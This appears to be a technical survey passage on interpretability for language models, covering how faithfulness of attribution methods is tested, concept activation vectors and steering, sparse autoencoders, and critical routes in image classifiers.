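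Test results can also be hard to interpret when the model writes a new answer. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) removed the sentences that each method selected and compared the new output with the original. Removal had a limited effect for every method, because a model can write plausible text from what it learned in training. A small change may therefore mean that the model already had the information, not that the attribution was wrong.

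### Text unlike the training data

Madsen and colleagues object that deleting words can change the output simply because the remaining text is broken, as in "acting, the runs thin". Some older language models were trained to fill in blanks in text, but models that generate text from left to right are trained on intact text. Researchers still test these models on unnatural inputs. Walker and Ewetz replace deleted sentences with tokens that normally mark the end of a text, and *Tracing the Evidence* replaces words in the question with padding.

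In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) proposed replacing the important words with fluent alternatives instead. They trained a second language model, the editor, to restore masked words in a text given its label. To test an attribution, they masked the 10% of tokens it ranked highest and had the editor fill the gaps to suit a different label. If the prediction didn't flip, they masked another 10%, up to 50%. A more faithful attribution should flip the prediction with fewer changes.

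They first used Gemma-2b, the small model under study, to check how natural the altered texts were. They counted a text as abnormal if Gemma gave it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original texts. These results are for film-review sentences and an off-the-shelf version of Gemma trained to follow instructions. The ranges cover three attribution methods and, in the first row, three editors.

| What happened to the important words | Abnormal texts |
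|---|---|
| An editor replaced them | 1.3–10.9% |
| The researchers erased them | 19.9–81.4% |
| The researchers hid them from the model's attention | 62.6–80.9% |
| A mask token replaced them | 93.3–98.5% |
| An unknown-word token replaced them | 97.3–99.8% |

For a version of Gemma fine-tuned on the same dataset, no kind of change made more than 2.3% of texts abnormal. On the off-the-shelf model, the choice of replacement also affected which attribution method ranked best. Different editors gave similar rankings of the methods, but the rankings from erasing and masking agreed poorly with each other. Deletion tests therefore seem least reliable on general-purpose models, which are the ones people use to generate text.

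The attributions also did worse on the off-the-shelf model. With one editor, the best method needed to mask an average of 33.4% of tokens on the fine-tuned model, compared with 44.6% for random scores, and 40.8% on the off-the-shelf model, compared with 44.8% for random scores. For news articles, no method consistently beat random scores on the off-the-shelf model. Integrated Gradients did about as badly as random scores on the film-review sentences for both models, but Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran it with only five steps, far fewer than Sundararajan and colleagues recommend.

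Every task in this study was classification, so open-ended text cannot explain the difference between the two versions of Gemma. The test is also hard to extend to open-ended text. With labels, it's clear when a prediction has flipped, but with a generated paragraph, someone has to decide how different a new answer must be to count as a flip.

More recently, *ICE* (2026) tested two attribution methods on seven language models and confirmed that faithfulness estimates depend on how the text is altered, with differences of up to 44 percentage points. Deletion tended to give higher estimates than other alterations on short texts and lower ones on long texts. In a third of the configurations, the attributions did worse than random ones.

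Other researchers have changed how they compute attributions. *LIME-LLM* (2026) has a language model fill the gaps that LIME would normally leave, while keeping every other word unchanged. A free paraphrase would change tone, grammar and vocabulary at once, and LIME's linear model could not separate their effects. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds a limited amount of noise to each word's embedding instead of removing the word.

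Fluent replacements have their own drawback, because a new word brings its own meaning. Changing "runs thin" to "runs smoothly" shows the effect of "thin" compared with "smoothly", not compared with making no comment on the plot.

### ReAGent and the problem with its scores

*ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) brought natural replacements to attribution for generated text. The method starts by giving the tokens in the context random scores. It then replaces about 30% of them, chosen at random, with predictions from RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in blanks, and measures how far the probability of the original next token falls. If it falls, the method raises the scores of the replaced tokens and lowers the others. It repeats this until the original next token stays among the language model's top three predictions even when the 70% of tokens with the lowest scores are replaced. ReAGent needs no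 gradients or access to the language model's weights.

Zhao and Shan compared it with seven other methods on six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. They measured comprehensiveness, which is how much the model's predictions change when the important words are missing, and sufficiency, which is how little they change when mainly the important words remain. They blanked each word's embedding at random, with a probability that depended on the word's score, instead of deleting a fixed number of words. The table gives the logarithm of each result divided by the result for random scores, so zero means no better than random.

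| Task | Comprehensiveness: ReAGent | Next best | Sufficiency: ReAGent | Next best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a related word, such as "Nashville" after "Tennessee" | 5.40 | 1.87 | 1.14 | 0.45 |
| Answering why-questions about a story | 4.50 | 2.16 | 1.02 | 0.05 |
| Continuing a biography | 1.98 | 1.91 | 1.09 | 0.77 |

These are large leads, though the evaluation had weaknesses. ReAGent uses natural words to calculate its scores, but the test blanks out embeddings, which again gives the model unnatural input.

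The other weakness, which Huang and Chan (2026) found in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, is that a method that gives high scores to many words keeps more of the text, because each score sets the odds of keeping a word. On film reviews with Llama-3.1-8B, random scores kept an average of 80 words and Integrated Gradients kept 18, so the random scores did better on sufficiency, 0.132 to 0.089.

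Their correction raises each score $s_i$ to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that every method has the same average:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of words and $\pi$ is the share of words the test should keep on average. The test is repeated for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95, and the area under the resulting curve is used.

ReAGent no longer stood out under the corrected tests. Its comprehensiveness, averaged over five datasets, was 0.761 on one model and 0.502 on the other, compared with 0.779 and 0.499 for random scores. On sufficiency, it beat random scores but did worse than every other method. These results may underrate ReAGent, because Huang and Chan capped replacement at 32 rounds to save computation, while Zhao and Shan's runs averaged between 108 and 364 rounds, depending on the model. Huang and Chan were also testing their own competing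 method, which ranked first on comprehensiveness.

The results also allow a rough comparison between labels and free text on the same models. Three of the five datasets required a label and two required open-ended text. On sufficiency, Integrated Gradients beat random scores by an average of 0.04 for labels and 0.13 for open-ended text on one model, and by 0.08 and 0.11 on the other. Comprehensiveness showed no clear pattern. These results give no sign that generation made the rankings worse, but the datasets differ in many ways, so the comparison doesn't show that attribution works better on generated text.

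### The impossibility theorem

Even when completeness holds, it may not tell users what they want to know. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, studied people who use an attribution to predict how a model would respond to a change in its input. Suppose a model has one input, its baseline is 0 and its real value is 1. Three different models could all have a score of 0 at the baseline and 1 at the real input:

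| How the score behaves as the input rises from 0 | Attribution | Effect of raising the input slightly above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily to 1 and keeps rising | 1 | Score rises |
| Reaches 1 halfway and then stays there | 1 | No change |
| Reaches 2 halfway and then falls, passing through 1 | 1 | Score falls |

There is only one input, so completeness gives it the whole change of 1 in each case. A user who sees only the attribution can't tell the three models apart, even though their gradients at the real input are 1, 0 and −2.

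The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It covers attribution methods that are complete and also linear, which means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function and baseline. Integrated Gradients and SHAP meet both conditions. Choose an input, one of its features and any two ways the score might respond to small changes in that feature, such as rising or falling. The theorem then requires that:

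- the feature can vary continuously over a range wider than those small changes
- the baseline gives some weight to values in that range beyond the small changes
- the possible models include any that behave in the chosen way nearby and follow a simple piecewise linear function elsewhere, a condition that reasonably large neural networks meet

Under these conditions, any rule that uses only the attribution to choose between the two behaviours satisfies

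$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

Specificity is the rule's lowest chance of being right across all models with the first behaviour, and sensitivity is its lowest chance of being right across all models with the second. Tossing a coin gives ½ for each, and no such rule can guarantee better results than guessing.

This result concerns the worst case, so it doesn't show that attributions are uninformative about every model, or about the models that training tends to produce. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested attribution methods on neural networks they trained on tabular data and images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Simpler methods such as plain gradients sometimes did better on tabular data, but no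 method did much better than guessing on images.

None of their experiments used language models, but the theorem does not depend on how many outputs a model has. Because embeddings vary continuously, it covers Integrated Gradients on an ordinary language model once someone has chosen a target score. Nguyen points out that Integrated Gradients is not complete on his mixture-of-experts model, so the theorem does not apply there. But losing completeness doesn't make the attributions better at predicting the model's behaviour.

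People usually want to know what would happen without a word or sentence, not after a slight change to its embedding. The theorem as stated doesn't apply when each sentence can only be present or absent, because the input no longer varies continuously, but a similar ambiguity remains. Suppose a document has two sentences relevant to an answer. In one case, both state the same fact, so the model needs only one of them. In another, it needs both. If the score is 1 when the model has enough information and 0 otherwise, each sentence has a Shapley value of ½ in both cases. Yet deleting one sentence changes nothing in the first case and leaves the model without enough information in the second.

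The simplest way to find out how a model behaves without a sentence is to remove the sentence and run the model. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend this kind of direct testing once the user has a specific question. Bogdan and colleagues test directly by resampling reasoning chains. Attribution is still useful for choosing which of many sentences to test first.

### Sanity checks

An attribution should also depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this on image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down. If a saliency map stays the same, it can't be explaining anything the network learned. They also compared maps from normally trained networks with maps from networks trained to memorise shuffled labels.

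Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights were random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

With random weights, the Integrated Gradients map still showed the outline of a bird, because the method multiplies gradients by the input's difference from the baseline. A person could easily mistake this map for a real explanation. But the signs of the attributions changed, and with signs included, their rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero.

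Sarpong and Commey regard these checks as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass them and still be useless in practice. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* shows that uninformative maps can easily score well on the weight test. It also finds that strongly active parts of the lower layers tend to keep a large influence on the output after the layers above them are randomized. Some similarity between the maps from before and after randomization may therefore be legitimate.

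The weight test works unchanged on a language model. The label test has no direct equivalent, because there are no labels to shuffle. The closest match would be retraining the model on scrambled text, but that would take a lot of compute and produce a model that writes nonsense.

*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to sparse autoencoders instead of input attributions. The study trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 7 billion parameters, using both the trained models and versions with random weights. A language model rated how well a short description of each feature matched the text that activated it. On one common measure, features from random models scored about as well as those from trained models, so a good score on that measure doesn't show that a feature reflects something the model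 learned.

### Whether attributions help people find errors

Attributions could pass all these tests and still be of little use to someone checking a model's answers. The user studies by Monteiro Paes and colleagues and by Yin and Neubig measured which heatmaps people preferred and how well people predicted the next word. They did not measure whether people found mistakes.

Tan and colleagues came closer to this question with the Qwen3 failures for which they had found a usable foil. For most of these failures in instruction-following, agent tasks and coding, they judged that the heatmap alone showed what had gone wrong. In one example, a user asked for a travel itinerary without commas, but the smallest model wrote one anyway. In that model's heatmap, the word "commas" in the prompt did not count against the comma, but in a larger model's heatmap it clearly did.

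Errors in mathematics were harder to explain, and many remained unexplained even after the researchers traced contributions through the model's layers. One model correctly began $(1.0175)^{20}$ as 1.4 but wrote 0 as the next digit instead of 1. The mistake was in the calculation, so showing which parts of the prompt influenced the output does little to explain it.

Tan and colleagues also found that masking about two of the highest-ranked tokens was usually enough to stop the model from choosing the wrong token. A developer could use the ranking to decide which part of a prompt to rewrite, although masked prompts may be abnormal inputs for these models too.

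The researchers already knew which token was wrong and what should have replaced it before they looked at a heatmap. That resembles debugging a known failure but leaves out the harder task of noticing an error in a fluent answer. Hindsight may also have made some heatmaps seem more revealing than they were. A study could test whether attributions help people find errors by giving participants answers with unmarked mistakes, showing heatmaps to only some participants, and counting both the errors they catch and the correct statements they wrongly reject. Asking participants whether the heatmaps were convincing would not be enough, since *ICE* found no correlation between how plausible explanations seem to people and how faithful they are.

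## Explaining by concepts when there is no class

The best-known concept method finds a direction inside the model that corresponds to an idea such as "praise for the acting", then scores how much that idea matters to the model's prediction of a class. Researchers have found such directions in language models fairly easily, but they have mostly scored importance on tasks with labels.

### How TCAV works

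Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, for image classifiers. On the film classifier, it would work like this:

1. Collect some reviews that praise the acting, and some random reviews for comparison.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Fit a linear classifier that separates the two sets of activations.
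4. Take the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the reviews with praise. This concept direction is the "concept activation vector".
5. For each review in the class "positive", calculate how fast the "positive" logit rises as the activations move in that direction.
6. Report the share of those reviews for which the logit rises.

The rate of change in step 5 is

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v$$

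where $a(x)$ is the layer's activations for review $x$, $h_k$ is the part of the network that turns them into the logit of class $k$, and $v$ is the concept direction, scaled to length 1. The TCAV score is then

$$\text{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

where $X_k$ is the set of examples of class $k$. Suppose the layer has only two units and the direction for praise is (0.6, 0.8):

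| Positive review | Slope of the logit, unit 1 | Slope of the logit, unit 2 | $S(x)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| B | 1.0 | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| D | −0.5 | 0.0 | −0.3 |

Three of the four values are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score uses only the sign of each value, so review B counts as much as review A.

Any two sets of examples yield a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore refit the direction, typically 500 times, against different random examples, and keep a concept only if its scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer of an image network, this test ruled out "dotted" for zebras despite its high score.

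They also tested the method on a case where they could work out the right answer. They trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, each with a caption printed in the image, and varied how often the captions were wrong. They then tested the networks on images without captions, where a network should do well only if it had relied on the picture. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely matched the results of this test. Fifty people who were shown saliency maps instead correctly picked the more important of the two concepts, picture or caption, only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

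### What is missing when a model writes text

A researcher can find a concept's direction without using the language model's output. They run the model on passages with and without praise for acting, fit the same linear classifier to its activations and take the classifier's direction. The TCAV score, however, needs a class logit to differentiate and a set of examples of the class to count over, and a language model writing about a film provides neither.

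A token is the obvious substitute for a class, but an imperfect one. A researcher could take every context in which the model wrote "enjoyed" and count how often moving the model's activations towards "praise for the acting" raises that token's logit. Those contexts would include sentences about meals and football matches, and they would leave out reviews in which the model wrote "loved" or "admired". Sorting whole answers into favourable and unfavourable ones avoids this problem, but the researcher then has to define the classes.

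For a single answer, $S(x)$ still makes sense with any of the usual target scores, such as the log-probability of the sentence. But the result describes only that answer, whereas TCAV was appealing because it described a whole class.

### Problems that classifiers already had

Concept directions were unreliable in some ways before anyone applied them to generated text. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, studied three problems in image classifiers:

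- Directions for the same concept in two layers generally do not have the same effect on the output, so the TCAV score can depend on the layer.
- A direction can mix concepts. One fitted to "striped" may also respond to "red", and the score then includes the effect of both.
- A direction can depend on position, and represent "stripes on the left" instead of stripes in general.

In a case study on skin cancer, mixed concepts made the TCAV results impossible to interpret. The choice of examples without the concept also substantially affected what the concept's direction meant.

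Those comparison examples act much like a foil. Kim and colleagues used this by fitting "striped" directly against "dotted" and "meshed", which isolates what distinguishes one texture from the others. People can easily forget that the comparison set shapes the result when it is just a random sample. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) showed how far this influence could go in the worst case by manipulating the direction on an image classifier to push the scores of chosen classes towards 0 or 1.

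Adding more random examples stabilises the direction but not necessarily the score. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that, under certain assumptions, the variance of the direction falls in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of random examples, but in their experiments the variance of the TCAV score stayed roughly the same. They suspect that some inputs have values of $S(x)$ close to zero, so a tiny change in direction flips their signs. If 40 of 100 reviews are like this, the score could move by as much as 0.4. *α-TCAV* (2026) also links the instability to counting only whether $S(x)$ is positive. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend averaging several runs with a modest number of random examples in each.

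All of these problems can also occur in a language model, so an odd result from a concept direction is weak evidence that generation caused it.

### Steering text with a concept direction

People now use concept directions in language models mainly to detect or change properties of text. To change a property, they add a multiple of its direction to the model's activations as it generates text, which is known as steering. *Controlling Large Language Models Through Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presents a steering method called GCAV.

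GCAV starts with about 100 pairs of contrasting prompts, such as requests for an insulting comment and for a polite one. It fits a logistic regression to the activations at each layer, which gives a direction and also an estimate of the probability that the output will contain the concept. It then calculates how far to move each input's activations $e$ to bring that probability to a chosen level $p_0$:

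$$\epsilon = \frac{\log\frac{p_0}{1-p_0} - b - w \cdot e}{\|w\|}$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and intercept of the regression. If $w \cdot e + b$ is 2, the estimated probability of a toxic answer is 0.88. With $\|w\| = 4$ and a target probability of 0.12, $\epsilon$ is −1, so GCAV subtracts one unit of the toxicity direction. If the probability is already low enough, GCAV changes nothing.

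Zhang and colleagues tested two versions on Llama-2-7b and its chat version. GCAV-Input uses all the prompt pairs, while GCAV-Output keeps only those for which the model's answers actually contained or lacked the concept. One task was to continue the 1,000 most toxic prompts in a dataset without being toxic, and another was to continue the opening of a negative film review in a positive tone. An automatic classifier scored each result.

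| Method | Toxicity, chat model | Toxicity, base model | Positive tone, chat model | Positive tone, base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0.181 | 0.415 | – | – |
| An instruction in the prompt | 0.191 | 0.445 | 0.528 | 0.478 |
| Arithmetic (adjusts token probabilities) | 0.163 | 0.214 | 0.484 | 0.496 |
| ActAdd (adds a fixed amount of a direction) | 0.162 | 0.403 | 0.424 | 0.455 |
| GCAV-Input | 0.123 | 0.349 | 0.501 | 0.469 |
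| GCAV-Output | 0.088 | 0.396 | 0.557 | 0.483 |

Lower toxicity scores and higher tone scores are better. On the chat model, GCAV-Output halved toxicity and did best on both tasks. Its advantage was much smaller on the base model. Arithmetic had the lowest toxicity on the base model, but Zhang and colleagues excluded it because it often wrote short, irrelevant replies such as "What?". They also write that their method consistently did best on tone, but Arithmetic scored higher on the base model, although its text was much less natural.

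GCAV can also steer several concepts at once. Zhang and colleagues gradually strengthened a "sports" direction while holding formality and sentiment at fixed settings. The text became more about sports, and the other two properties stayed fairly stable. When they used ActAdd instead, the topic hardly changed, but formality and sentiment varied a lot.

ICLR Blogposts' *Steering LLMs' Behavior with Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) looked for the limits of this technique, mostly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. A direction for Python led the model to include code in some answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming. Directions for languages, jokes and fairy tales also worked, but others did not, including these:

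- remember that 9.11 is less than 9.8
- take a different name and developer
- repeat every word twice
- include a particular symbol in the answer

The experimenters concluded that concept directions can change the style of a whole text with little effort but fail on short pieces of knowledge. The failures also included two matters of format, repeating words and adding a symbol. In those two cases, the direction could not produce the behaviour by itself, but it could cancel an explicit request for it in the prompt. The post gives sample answers rather than success rates, so the boundary between what works and what doesn't is only approximate.

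The linear classifiers behind the failed directions were quite accurate, which is not very surprising because only one of the two sets of instructions contained the extra request. An accurate classifier shows that the model's activations reflect the request, but its direction may still fail to make the model carry it out.

The post also compared two directions for French. One came from English instructions with a request to answer in French, and the other from instructions translated into French. Both classifiers were accurate, but the direction from translated instructions left much less English in the answers. As with image classifiers, the examples determined what each direction meant, and the label "French" did not show the difference.

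### Why steering does not show what the model used

When Zhang and colleagues steered a model towards sports and asked it to introduce a building, it described a sports stadium. The direction can make the model write about sports, but this doesn't show that the concept influenced the building the model would have described without steering.

Steering shows what the model would do with a large amount of a concept, but the explanation of an ordinary answer depends on how much of the concept was present. Suppose that each unit of movement along the direction for praise raises the logit of "enjoyed" by 0.5. Adding 6 units raises the logit by 3, which makes the word about 20 times as likely relative to the alternatives. If the activation in the unsteered answer was only 0.1 units above its usual level, the concept contributed 0.05 to the logit. Large movements can also produce activations that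 never occur in normal use, much as deleting words can produce text unlike any the model was trained on.

TCAV has a milder form of the same problem. $S(x)$ can be positive for a review that never mentions acting, because it measures how more praise of the acting would change the class score.

A better test is to remove the concept from an ordinary run and check whether the output changes. The result can still mislead if the direction used to represent the concept mixes several concepts, or if the model can produce the same answer another way. Dupre la Tour and Mossing's study of misaligned answers combined evidence from the model's own answers with steering, but relied on sorting those answers into good and bad.

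### Where labels returned

The most direct tests of a concept's importance in language models have come from classification tasks. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the explanations that models write for their own answers are true. If a model labelled an article "business" because the article mentions a merger, as the model's explanation states, then removing the concept of mergers from its activations should make that label less likely.

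Another language model picks out the concepts mentioned in the explanation. For each one, Bhan and colleagues calculate a direction $c$ by subtracting the average activation of texts without the concept from the average for texts with it. They then subtract growing amounts of the direction from the activations $h$ at the end of the text,

$$h \leftarrow h - \lambda c, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

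and fit a straight line to the probability of the chosen label as $\lambda$ increases. The slope measures the concept's importance, and the faithfulness of the explanation is the share of its concepts that count as important. (Taken literally, the formulas count a concept when removing it raises the label's probability, which is presumably a slip in the sign.)

The table gives average faithfulness when the label was correct, for news articles (AGNews) and legal provisions (Ledgar).

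| Model | AGNews | Ledgar |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 54.6% | 58.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 96.0% | 56.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 86.6% | 94.8% |

Larger models were not consistently more faithful. These percentages also depend on how well the subtraction isolates each concept. Subtracting the full direction turns an average text with the concept into an average text without it, but it moves a text that never contained the concept just as far in an unnatural direction. So an explanation that cites an absent concept could still get credit.

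Bhan and colleagues used a different test for questions that take two steps, such as the home country of the director of *Persona*. The answer is Sweden, and the intermediate concept is the director, Ingmar Bergman. They checked whether they could detect the intermediate concept named in the explanation inside the model, but not whether removing it changed the answer. They chose detection because each explanation has a single intermediate concept. Detection is weaker evidence than removal, since a model can represent Bergman without using that concept to reach "Sweden". Even when models answered correctly, the researchers could detect the correct intermediate concept only 48% to 65% of the time. The models may sometimes have taken a shortcut, or the detector may have missed the concept.

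TCAV itself is still used where a label exists. *Scalable and Explainable Learner-Video Interaction Prediction using Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) applies it to a system that predicts how learners interact with videos. The system has an output logit to differentiate and a set of positive predictions to count over, so the original method works almost unchanged.

On the demonstration website for the Interpreto library, Poché and colleagues likewise provide concepts for whole classes when the model is a classifier, but only analyses of individual texts when it generates text. They describe how a class-wide view can help someone debug an emotion classifier. The highlighted words look plausible even when the predictions are wrong, but the concepts for each class suggest that the model does not separate "fear" from "sadness" well. Further checks then show that two data sources number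 the emotions differently. To find a similar pattern in generated text, someone would need to compare a group of texts.

### Concepts that nobody chose in advance

TCAV can test only the concepts a researcher thinks of. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a set of features from the model's activations, without labels or examples of any concept. It turns an activation $h$ into a longer list of numbers $z$ and then tries to rebuild $h$ from it:

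$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

In a common version, $\sigma$ sets all but the $k$ largest entries of $z$ to zero. With $k = 10$, the autoencoder must reconstruct each activation from just ten of its thousands of features. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a single idea, since individual neurons often respond to several unrelated ones.

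This works as well for open-ended text as for classification, because training needs only activations. But training doesn't name the features or measure their importance. Poché and colleagues treat naming and measuring importance as separate steps in Interpreto. To name a feature, the software lists the words or passages that activate it most, or uses a language model to propose a label. To measure a feature's importance, it uses gradients of the output with respect to that feature, so someone again has to choose a target score.

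In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue that naming features has a more basic problem, which is that there is no settled theory of how features relate to human concepts. Without one, it's unclear what would count as a feature capturing a concept. The tests on models with random weights showed that a plausible label is not enough.

Their proposal defines concepts without reference to a class, as hidden variables, such as tense, topic or sentiment, that gave rise to the text. They prove that, under certain conditions, the activations used to predict the next token are approximately a weighted sum of the log-probabilities of these variables given the text so far. A method could then try to recover each log-probability. However, the proof assumes that the text so far almost completely determines the hidden variables, which is doubtful for a short or ambiguous prompt.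 It also assumes that the text comes from variables people can interpret, and someone still has to name the components the method recovers.

In classification, labels can determine which features matter. Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues (2025) introduce a method called ClassifSAE in *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification*. It trains a sparse autoencoder together with a small classifier that must reproduce the language model's own labels from a limited set of features. This pushes label-relevant information into that set. A further penalty discourages features that are active for too many texts.

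They compared it with other concept-finding methods on seven models and four classification datasets, using 20 concepts each time. The table shows average results for the two largest models other than Mistral-7B. "Labels changed" is how often removing a concept changed the label of a text in which it was active. "Coherence" is the similarity in meaning between texts that activate a concept, as measured by a separate model.

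| Method | GPT-J: labels changed | GPT-J: coherence | Llama 8B: labels changed | Llama 8B: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConceptSHAP | 2.9% | 0.26 | 2.4% | 0.39 |
| HI-Concept | 26.2% | 0.06 | 7.3% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary sparse autoencoder | 9.0% | 0.15 | 16.0% | 0.07 |
| ClassifSAE | 12.0% | 0.47 | 17.6% | 0.37 |

HI-Concept, which Le Bail and colleagues describe as the previous state of the art, trains its concepts directly to influence the label. Its concepts had the most influence on six of the seven models, but they were much less coherent than those of ClassifSAE, which had the most coherent concepts on six of the seven. Le Bail and colleagues conclude that current methods have to trade influence against interpretability. This trade-off appears even when a model only chooses from a short list of labels, so text generation does not cause it.

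ClassifSAE's training and the test of influence both depend on those labels. For a model writing a film summary, "labels changed" would mean nothing until someone decided which summaries count as the same.

### Categories for whole passages

Researchers can try to define classes for generated text. In *Beyond Tokens in Language Models*, Benito-Rodriguez, Nasufi and colleagues (2025) did this for roughly paragraph-length passages, using five categories: instructions, explanation, speech, narrative and code. They wrote 669 prompts designed to elicit varied texts, had Mistral-7B-Instruct answer them, and used GPT-4 to divide the answers into passages and label each one. People then reviewed the labels and removed mistakes.

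Next, they ran each passage through Mistral-7B, averaged its activations at each layer, and trained simple classifiers to predict the category. The best classifier reached an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means no errors. On a collection of web texts with eight categories, such as news reports, opinion and personal blogs, the best score was 0.71. In both cases the classifiers did better than on activations from a copy of Mistral with random weights, so they were using something the model had learned.

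These results show that the activations contain enough information to tell the categories apart, but not that Mistral organises its own writing around them. The researchers picked the categories, wrote prompts to elicit them and had another model apply the labels. Code and narrative differ so much in vocabulary and punctuation that almost any good representation of text would separate them. A classifier might separate British from American spelling just as well, and few people would conclude that spelling is a basic unit of the model's behaviour. The lower score on the web texts suggests that success depends heavily on which categories the analyst picks, although the two datasets differ in other ways.

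Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues also plotted the passages and found clusters that partly matched their five categories. They take this as a promising sign that the model captures the categories. But the plots use representations from Qwen3-Embedding, a different model, so they are evidence about the texts rather than about Mistral.

The experiment also has the model read existing passages. To treat "narrative" as a class of output, a researcher would want to predict from the prompt alone that the model will write a narrative, which Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues leave for future work. Using the category in a TCAV score would also be difficult, because Mistral has no "narrative" logit. The researchers could use their own classifier's score instead, but the result would then describe what influences that classifier rather than what influences Mistral's writing.

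Several experiments could show whether a set of categories comes more from the model or from the analyst. Researchers could compare these five with rival ways of sorting the same passages, or group the activations without labels and see whether similar categories emerge. The most informative experiment would be to change the activations that distinguish narrative from explanation just before a new passage begins, then see whether the model writes a different kind of passage on the same subject. A positive result would still have the usual limitation of steering, so the researchers would also need to remove the distinction from ordinary runs and check whether the model still switched between narrative and explanation where it normally would.

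## From class routes to task circuits

Class routes show which parts of a classifier handle each class. Language models have no classes, so the closest equivalent is to group prompts by task and look for the circuit that performs each one. Researchers can find such circuits, but it is less clear whether different tasks use different circuits.

### Routes in image classifiers

Wang, Su and colleagues, in *Interpret Neural Networks by Identifying Critical Data Routing Paths* (2018), worked mainly on VGG-16, an image classifier. They attached an adjustable gate to each channel, a unit that looks for one pattern across the whole image. The gate multiplies the channel's output by a number $\lambda_k$, so a gate of 0 switches the channel off. For each image, they adjusted the gates to minimise

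$$L(p, q) + \gamma \sum_k \lambda_k, \qquad \lambda_k \ge 0$$

where $p$ is the network's original set of class probabilities, $q$ is the set it gives with the gates in place, and $L$ is the cross-entropy, which is lowest when the two match. The first term preserves the prediction and the second pushes gates towards zero. After 30 rounds, they kept the best gates that left the top label unchanged.

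On 50,000 photographs, an average of 13.5% of the channels stayed on. Two simpler methods, which removed the channels with the smallest weights or activations until the label changed, kept about 89%. In the full network, switching off the top 1% of each route, or 0.13% of all channels, cut accuracy by about 34%.

The method finds each of these routes from one image without using the image's true class, which matters only when the routes are compared. Routes for images of the same class tended to cluster together in the higher layers, and much less in the lower layers. Routes also formed groups within a class. For photographs of tench, a kind of fish, the groups were side views of the fish, anglers holding one, and a mix of difficult images.

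Yu, Qin and Chen (2018), in *Distilling Critical Paths in Convolutional Neural Networks*, started from the class instead. They used a version of VGG-16 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. They scored each channel for a class by multiplying its average activation on images of that class by the size of the derivative of the class's logit with respect to the channel. They kept the top 10% of channels in each of the last six convolutional layers and everything in the earlier layers.

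Yu and colleagues describe the resulting routes as almost exclusive to their classes. Without retraining, the reduced networks recognised 98.6% of images of their own class and wrongly accepted 11.0% of images from other classes. Because CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, that 11.0% means about half the images that the "cat" network accepts would not be cats. The claim of exclusivity also covers only the upper layers, because every class shares the lower ones.

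### Keeping the answer by another route

A small subnetwork that gives the right answer may not be the part the full network used. Suppose unit A has an activation of 3, unit B computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(3 - A)$, and the output is $A + B$. In the full network, B is 0 and the output of 3 comes entirely from A. If we remove A, B rises to 3 and the output stays the same. A search for the smallest subnetwork that preserves the output could therefore keep only B, even though B was inactive when the full network processed the image.

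In *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways* (2021), Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues showed that this happens in practice. They wrote a deliberately bad pruning algorithm that removes the least important active units first and never removes inactive ones. When it had reduced VGG-16 to 10% of its units, about 69% of the remaining units had been inactive in the full network. The figure for Wang and colleagues' method was much lower, about 8%, but only because that method starts with every gate at 1. When Khakzar and colleagues started the gates at random values, the routes drifted much further from the originally active units.

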